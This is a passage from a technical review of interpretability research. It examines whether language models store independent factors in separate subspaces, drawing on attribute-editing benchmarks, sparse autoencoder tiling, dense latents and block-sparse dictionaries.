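The residual stream was probably wide enough for the six city attributes to have orthogonal subspaces. The best method worked with subspaces of about 164 dimensions, or 4% of the 4,096, so all six would fit in fewer than 1,000. But most of the attributes aren't independent. A city's country determines its continent and usually its language, so if changing the country in the model also changes the language, that may be a correct inference. Country and language were hard to separate with every supervised method, although language and continent could be separated.

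The result for latitude and longitude is harder to explain. Engels and colleagues chose this pair to illustrate separable features, and Huang and colleagues describe the two as less correlated than several other pairs. Yet no method they tested could change one without affecting the other. Both answers are numbers in similar formats, so the two attributes may share a mechanism for producing numbers.

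Later benchmarks kept the idea but changed the details. *MIB* (2025) uses only the country, continent and language of cities, and half of its replacement prompts ask about a different attribute from the original prompt. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses the same benchmark's scoring. In *SAEBench* (2025), a supervised method that combined a learned subspace with a learned selection of dimensions scored 0.87, so some attributes can be separated much better than the original results suggested. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) trained a subspace in Llama 3.1 8B to isolate a city's language from five other attributes, and sampled examples of the intended change five times as often as examples of the others. Such weightings affect the balance between intended changes and side effects, so scores are hard to compare across studies.

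As with belief patching, a high score on these benchmarks shows that clean edits exist, not that the subspaces for different attributes are orthogonal.

Concepts that vary independently can be hard to edit separately. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and controlled how strongly these concepts were correlated in the data used to find features. In Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, they strengthened the learned feature that best matched each concept, then divided the effect on that concept by the total effect on the values of all the other concepts. The average ratio was between 0.25 and 0.84 in every setting, so the side effects added up to more than the intended effect. With seven to nine other values, a ratio of 0.5 means the average side effect was about a quarter of the intended one.

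The side effects were widespread even when the concepts were almost uncorrelated. They may be partly due to the strength of the edits, which set each feature to five times its highest normal value. A feature that detects a concept in the input may also differ from the one that controls it in the output.

When Mueller and colleagues strengthened two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (R² of at least 0.98). They interpret this as evidence that the features act on separate subspaces, and conclude that separate subspaces do not guarantee selective edits. But additive effects only rule out an interaction between the edits, and the subspaces can still overlap. In the two-number example, adding both p and q changes a and b by exactly the sum of what each does alone, although the two probes are 135 degrees apart.

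### Dividing the space without labels

All these studies start from quantities a researcher chose, so they can miss factors nobody thought to look for. Huang and Hahn's method, neighbour distance minimisation, divides the whole activation space without labels. It rotates the space and splits it into blocks so that, within each block, activations lie close to their nearest neighbours. A block that holds one group of mutually exclusive features should contain relatively few distinct patterns, so close neighbours are common. Mixing several independent groups in one block produces many more combinations, which are further apart.

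Huang and Hahn report that the resulting subspaces are mostly interpretable and less dependent on one another, although the division is not yet fine enough. The method requires the subspaces to be orthogonal and their dimensions to add up to the model's width, so it can't test whether independent factors overlap. If a model stored the state of a chess game and the stage of a recipe in the same dimensions, both would be in the same subspace. One way to look for such sharing would be to check whether a subspace represents different things in different kinds of text, and whether those things ever occur together.

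## What feature dictionaries show

Most searches for a model's features without labels use sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions from the model's activations. Unlike Huang and Hahn's method, a sparse autoencoder doesn't force anything to be orthogonal, so in principle it could reveal factors that overlap. But it represents each activation as a sum of a few directions, while a belief about a factor usually takes up two or more dimensions, so the number of directions in a dictionary is a poor measure of how crowded the residual stream is.

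### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a value for each of its units, or latents:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ),

where eᵢ is the direction that latent i reads and bᵢ is a bias. The decoder multiplies each value by the latent's own direction dᵢ and adds up the results, plus a constant vector, to get a reconstruction x′. Training minimises

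‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on active latents, and λ sets its strength. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k latents with the largest values, a rule called TopK.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Many latents had a clear meaning, such as one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did.

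The researchers set the size of the dictionary before training, and the method assumes superposition, so finding twelve million directions in a single residual stream does not by itself show superposition on that scale. The method also assumes that features are sparse, since a feature that is always active incurs the sparsity penalty on every token. Each latent can represent only an amount along one direction, so a quantity that needs two dimensions takes several latents.

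### Many latents for one belief

In the earlier example of a three-state factor, the belief is h = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + p₃w₃, where the w's are unit vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane. Three latents with these directions can reconstruct every belief exactly. Because the three vectors sum to zero, subtracting the smallest probability from all three activations leaves h unchanged and sets at least one activation to zero, so at most two latents have to be active.

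The L1 penalty favours a larger dictionary. The belief [1/2, 1/2, 0] lies halfway between w₁ and w₂ and has a length of 1/2. To reconstruct it, the first two latents each need a value of 1/2, for a total of 1. A fourth latent pointing at this belief could reconstruct it alone with a value of 1/2, which halves the penalty. The same is true of every direction between two existing latents, so adding latents keeps lowering the loss even though three are already enough to reconstruct any point in the plane.

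Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove a general version in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. If a feature is spread evenly over a sphere in its subspace and λ is small enough, adding a suitable direction to a complete orthogonal basis always lowers the penalised loss. The proof doesn't cover TopK, but a tight limit on active latents can have the same effect.

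Suppose that only one latent can be active for the factor. With N evenly spaced latents, some beliefs are 180/N degrees away from the nearest one, and the error is then sin(180°/N) times the length of h. Keeping the error below 10% of the length takes 32 latents, and keeping it below 5% takes 63. For a feature of dimension d and length t, reconstructed to within ε by at most k active latents, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the dictionary needs at least a constant times

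(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

latents whenever k is smaller than d. In a plane with one active latent, halving the error doubles this bound. In ten dimensions, it multiplies the bound by 512.

With 32 latents for each factor, a dictionary for the five-factor networks of Shai and colleagues would have 160 latents. This exceeds the network's width of 120, even though the beliefs need only ten dimensions and only latents for the same factor overlap. Having more latents than dimensions is therefore not evidence of superposition by itself. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) use a better measure. They add up the dimensions of the subspaces that the concepts occupy and count it as superposition only if the total exceeds the width. Applying this to a trained model requires knowing which latents belong to the same concept.

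### Tiling in language models

Bhalla and colleagues call it "tiling" when each latent covers a small region of a larger shape. They distinguish two forms. In shattering, different regions activate almost entirely different latents. In dilution, many redundant latents are active at once, and no small group of them can reconstruct the shape. The alternative to tiling is capture, where a small, fixed group of latents spans the whole subspace and is active wherever the concept is.

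To see when each occurs, they built 48 shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices, and placed each in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. They then trained TopK dictionaries of 512 latents on sums of a few shapes. Small groups of latents reconstructed the shapes best when about four latents were active. Allowing fewer led to shattering, and allowing more led to dilution. The number of active latents can therefore determine whether a concept appears as a few latents or as many.

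The researchers also trained dictionaries of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined concepts such as colours, temperatures, days and years. On average, the explained variance levelled off only when they used many more latents than the concept's subspace has dimensions, which is a sign of dilution. Some of the latents for years fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others carried information about the decade.

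The angles between latents were a poor guide to which ones belonged together. The researchers took the three most relevant latents for each of three concepts (days, colours and temperatures) and compared ways of grouping them. Grouping them by the similarity of their decoder directions failed to separate the concepts. Grouping them by how often they fired together worked better, as did using Ising couplings, which estimate how strongly two latents directly promote or suppress each other's firing. The test covered only nine latents, but the result is plausible because two latents for the same concept can be perpendicular if they span a plane, or point in opposite directions if they lie on opposite sides of a circle.

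### Looking for beliefs in Gemma

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) tried to reconstruct beliefs that are split among several latents. The method first sorts the decoder directions into clusters that each lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. This can group perpendicular latents, which comparing pairs cannot do, if the subspace contains more latents than dimensions. A second network, AANet, then describes each cluster's contribution to an activation as a mixture of a few corner points. If the cluster represents a belief, the corners should correspond to hidden states and the mixture weights to their probabilities.

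Levinson first tested the method on a transformer of width 128, trained on five factors of the same kinds that Shai and colleagues used. The dictionary had 256 latents, which Levinson divided into six clusters. Five clusters each matched a different factor, and the sixth appeared to be noise. The clusters predicted the beliefs about the Mess3 factors with R² values of 0.89, 0.72 and 0.31, and those about the Bloch Walks with 0.58 and 0.55, for a mean of 0.61.

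Recovering all five factors without labels is encouraging, but these figures come from the best of many settings, and Levinson could identify that setting only because the true beliefs were known. The limit on active latents doesn't explain the modest R² values. Three latents per factor, with at most two active, could reconstruct all the beliefs exactly. That requires at most ten active latents in total, and the best dictionary allowed 12. But the activations also contain other information, such as the current token, and the dictionary had to reconstruct that too.

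Levinson then applied the method to layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B, using a public dictionary of 16,384 latents. Clustering the latents once into 512 groups and once into 768 produced 13 candidates, with 4 to 26 latents each. Eleven resembled triangles, and two had four corners. For comparison, Levinson sorted the latents at random into groups of the same sizes. Only three of these random groups passed the same geometric screening.

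The main test checks whether the mixture weights predict the model's next-token log-probabilities better than the best single latent in the cluster does. It uses the 50 tokens whose log-probabilities vary most and picks the best latent separately for each token. If the latents merely tile a region, the best latent should do as well as the weights. The weights did significantly better in three real clusters for activations near the corners and in four for activations in the interior. Two clusters passed both tests, so 5 of the 13 passed at least one.

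No null cluster passed either test. According to the caption of the results table, one null cluster passed in the interior. This is probably a mistake, because the table lists a p-value of 1.00 there for all three null clusters, and Levinson writes in the text that none passed.

The contrast between real and null clusters is weaker than it looks. If the five passes had fallen at random among the 16 clusters, all three null clusters would have failed 29% of the time. The comparison was also harder for the null clusters, which had 17, 47 and 51 latents, so their best single latent usually came from a larger pool. The small p-values, some below 10⁻¹⁵, were calculated as if the 50 tokens were independent, even though their log-probabilities come from the same activations. The difference at the screening stage is better evidence. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, and the clusters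 were independent, a split of at least 13 to 3 in favour of the real ones would happen about 1% of the time.

Passing the test also doesn't show that a cluster represents a belief. The weights of a triangle contain two free numbers, while a single latent provides one, so two unrelated features in the same cluster could beat the best single latent. A fairer test would compare the weights with the best pair of latents.

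Levinson also pushed activations towards a chosen corner and had another language model judge whether the continuation fitted that corner's description. This test separated real from null clusters poorly. The eight real clusters whose corners were recognisable enough to test scored between 0.12 and 0.42, and the null clusters scored between 0.15 and 0.36.

A cluster of six latents had the highest score. Levinson interprets its corners as third-person, first-person and second-person text. It is the only cluster that both passed the mixture test and outperformed every null cluster at steering. But at each corner, a single latent accounts for at least 97% of the cluster's activity. Automatic descriptions of these three latents mention code, charitable donations and conversational phrases, none of which obviously concerns grammatical person. In the interior, where a model would be undecided between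 states, the mixture weights had no predictive power (an R² of about 0, compared with 0.09 for the best latent). This cluster therefore looks more like three alternatives than a graded belief.

Levinson calls the findings preliminary. The true beliefs are known in the toy model, but no comparable dataset gives the correct belief about a hidden variable of ordinary text, such as its register.

### Do independent factors share directions?

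Levinson remarks that the toy network represents several independent factors along shared linear directions. This seems to contradict the near-orthogonality that Shai and colleagues found. As evidence, Levinson plots the activations along their principal components and colours each point by one factor's current output. For example, the third and fourth components separate the outputs of both Bloch Walks and one Mess3 factor.

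Principal components can mix factors that are exactly orthogonal. Suppose one factor varies along a direction u with variance 1, and another along a perpendicular direction v with variance 0.98. If the two are uncorrelated in the sample, the principal components are u and v. But a correlation of 0.01, which is a typical size for a chance correlation in a sample of 10,000, rotates the components by about 22 degrees. The first component becomes 0.92u + 0.38v, so position along it depends on both factors. If the variances are equal, any nonzero correlation rotates the components by 45 degrees. Levinson's network has three factors of one kind and two of another, so some probably have similar variances.

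Levinson also found latents that responded to several factors. One fired near the same corner of all three Mess3 triangles and at the centre of both Bloch Walk discs. This doesn't settle the question either, because a latent that points between two orthogonal planes responds to both, so the dictionary may be mixing factors that are separate in the network.

The two studies also looked at different layers. Shai and colleagues measured overlap mostly after the last layer, while Levinson's plots come from layer 1, where much of the activation may still reflect the current token. Factors could overlap in layer 1 and separate in later layers.

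To resolve the disagreement, a researcher could use vary-one analysis to find each factor's subspace in Levinson's network, then compute the overlap for all ten pairs. In the example with u and v, this overlap is zero regardless of which way the principal components point. The researcher could repeat the measurement at every layer and compare it with the overlap between random subspaces of the same dimensions, to see whether the factors share directions and whether this changes with depth.

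### Latents that are active most of the time

The beliefs in the five-factor networks are dense, since every factor matters at every token. Dictionaries trained on language models also contain dense latents, which some researchers have treated as faults and tried to remove by changing the training loss. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dictionary training produces these latents regardless of what the model represents. They took the latents active on more than 10% of tokens at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, deleted the subspace they span from the activations, and trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary had far fewer dense latents, but deleting the subspace of an equal number of sparser latents did not have this effect. The dense latents therefore reflect something in the residual stream.

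Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens came in pairs that pointed in nearly opposite directions. A latent's value can't be negative, so a dictionary needs two latents to represent one quantity that can be positive or negative. This is the simplest form of tiling, with two latents for one dimension. Opposite pairs also appeared in the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, but each of those pairs held two independent, sparse features. Two independent, dense features would often be active together and cancel, so the pairs here more likely represent a signed quantity or two mutually exclusive alternatives.

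Some dense latents track position in a sentence or paragraph, some affect how uncertain the model's prediction is, and others promote words that begin with a certain letter. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found. Their figures imply about 105 dense latents at layer 25, which span at most 105 of the model's 2,304 dimensions. If these latents include all of the model's dense features, the model has more than enough dimensions to keep those features orthogonal to one another, and any shortage of dimensions comes from the sparse features.

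Another group of dense pairs may be evidence that the model reuses the same direction for different things. Within a passage, the active latent in such a pair often switches when the topic changes. The two latents in one pair seemed to track facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare and a press conference in another.

To test this, Sun and colleagues pushed the model along these directions and asked another model which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs with the best results, the answer was unclear in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same passage, but in 53–80% when they came from other passages. The same dimension may therefore represent whichever contrast matters at the moment, much as factors that are never in use together could share a subspace. But they can't rule out that each direction has one general meaning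 that is hard to describe.

They also warn that dense latents may span the right subspace without matching the model's own dense features. When several features are almost always active, many combinations of them reconstruct the activations equally well, so the angles between individual dense latents are weak evidence about the angles between factors.

### Are the directions the model's own?

If a model builds its activations from single directions, dictionaries of different sizes should find many of the same directions. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove a theorem based on this idea. Suppose every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed set, with non-negative weights, and every combination of K directions occurs with sufficiently varied weights. Then no other dictionary can reconstruct the activations exactly with fewer active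 latents. A dictionary with fewer latents in total would sometimes need at least twice as many active latents.

The theorem also requires that no small combination of directions cancels out. A belief triangle with corners 120 degrees apart violates this condition, because the three directions sum to zero. The theory therefore covers single features but excludes the most compact way to store a factor.

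Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, while principal components shared at most 15%, with a median of 1%.

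Peng and colleagues counted two directions as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. Latents that tile a subspace can also meet this standard. Four evenly spaced latents in a plane come within 45 degrees of every direction in it, so each latent in a coarse tiling would have a match in a finer one. But in a fine tiling, most latents would have several matches. When the researchers counted only pairs in which neither latent had any other match, the share for different text collections hardly changed, at 25–57%. Most of the shared latents therefore seem to be isolated directions rather than pieces of a finely tiled subspace.

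This is good evidence for one-dimensional features in text embeddings. It may not apply to the residual stream of a model that predicts tokens, because an embedding summarises a finished text and doesn't need to encode a continually updated prediction of what comes next.

Stability also depends on how many latents can be active at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares dictionaries that differ only in their random starting point. It reports that after training on a billion tokens, about 64% of latents are stable with 64 active, 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. This is consistent with the theory of atomic features, which guarantees recovery only at a suitable level of sparsity. Bhalla and colleagues offer another explanation for instability, which is that a curved shape has many equally good tilings and each training run can find a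 different one.

Good scores on standard tests don't show that a dictionary has found the right directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four dictionary designs on synthetic activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all for the most common features. TopK, the fourth, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, the other three designs recovered almost none of the directions, even though the activations contained enough information for TopK to recover 99.9%.

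The researchers then trained dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B and kept every decoder direction close to its random starting point, with a cosine of at least 0.8. These restricted dictionaries scored almost as well as ordinary ones. They scored 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary dictionaries, on how well short descriptions predicted when latents fire. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when a single latent had to identify a concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 on the RAVEL editing test.

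A cosine of 0.8 with its starting point still leaves a direction a lot of freedom. It can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting point, which is far more than chance in 2,304 dimensions. Frozen random directions are a stricter control, and they did worse. They scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on RAVEL, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary dictionaries, and in one comparison they explained 58% of the variance rather than 85%. Learning the directions does help, but if dictionaries tied to random directions can pass most tests, interpretable latents are weak evidence that a model has a separate feature for each of them.

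### Dictionaries built from subspaces

A dictionary can also use whole subspaces as its units. In the block-sparse featurizer (Fel et al., 2026), each unit is a block of a few directions. The dictionary selects the most active blocks and places no limit on the values inside them, so a complete belief triangle can be one unit.

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested this design on 64 line segments and 64 curved shapes in a 128-dimensional space, with four present in each example. Each segment needs one dimension and each curved shape at least two, so making them all orthogonal would take at least 192 dimensions, more than the space has. Blocks of three dimensions recovered the shapes with an average R² of 0.77, versus 0.36 for the single latents of an ordinary dictionary. Grouping the ordinary latents after training raised their R² to 0.60–0.65.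 When some shapes tended to occur together, the grouped latents fell to 0.41–0.59, while the blocks stayed at 0.77.

This makes block dictionaries promising for finding overlapping factors, because they can recover subspaces in superposition. But they sometimes split a single shape, nearly always between two blocks. The two blocks first learned similar parts of the shape, with about twice the overlap of random blocks, and then moved apart until they were almost orthogonal. Finding two orthogonal blocks in a trained model is therefore not enough to show that it has two factors. The opposite error also occurred, with one block holding up to three unrelated line segments. Dictionaries with blocks of different sizes should have avoided this, but every attempt to train them failed.

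Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the splitting with a rule, Tournament Top-K, that stops two strongly overlapping blocks from being active on the same input. The share of well-recovered shapes rose from 0.77 to 0.90. However, the rule forces blocks that are active together to be nearly orthogonal, so researchers can't use it to test whether a model arranges its factors that way.

Dalili and Mahdavi trained a similar dictionary on the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, with an extra penalty that lets each group of latents use only as many dimensions as it needs. In Mistral, one group contained all the months, arranged in a ring in calendar order. An ordinary dictionary spread the months over many latents. Among the latents selected for responding to month names, the 12 most important accounted for only 28% of the activity, while two groups in the new dictionary accounted for 67% of the corresponding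 activity. On GPT-2, the groups also predicted individual members of a family of concepts more accurately from a few numbers, but the overall reconstruction was worse.

These results suggest that some features in language models are easier to describe as subspaces, and that ordinary dictionaries break these features up. They don't show how the subspaces of independent factors are arranged. An ordinary block dictionary could help researchers find out by letting them compare the overlap between blocks with how often the blocks are active together. They would first have to merge blocks that hold parts of the same factor and split blocks that hold several factors.
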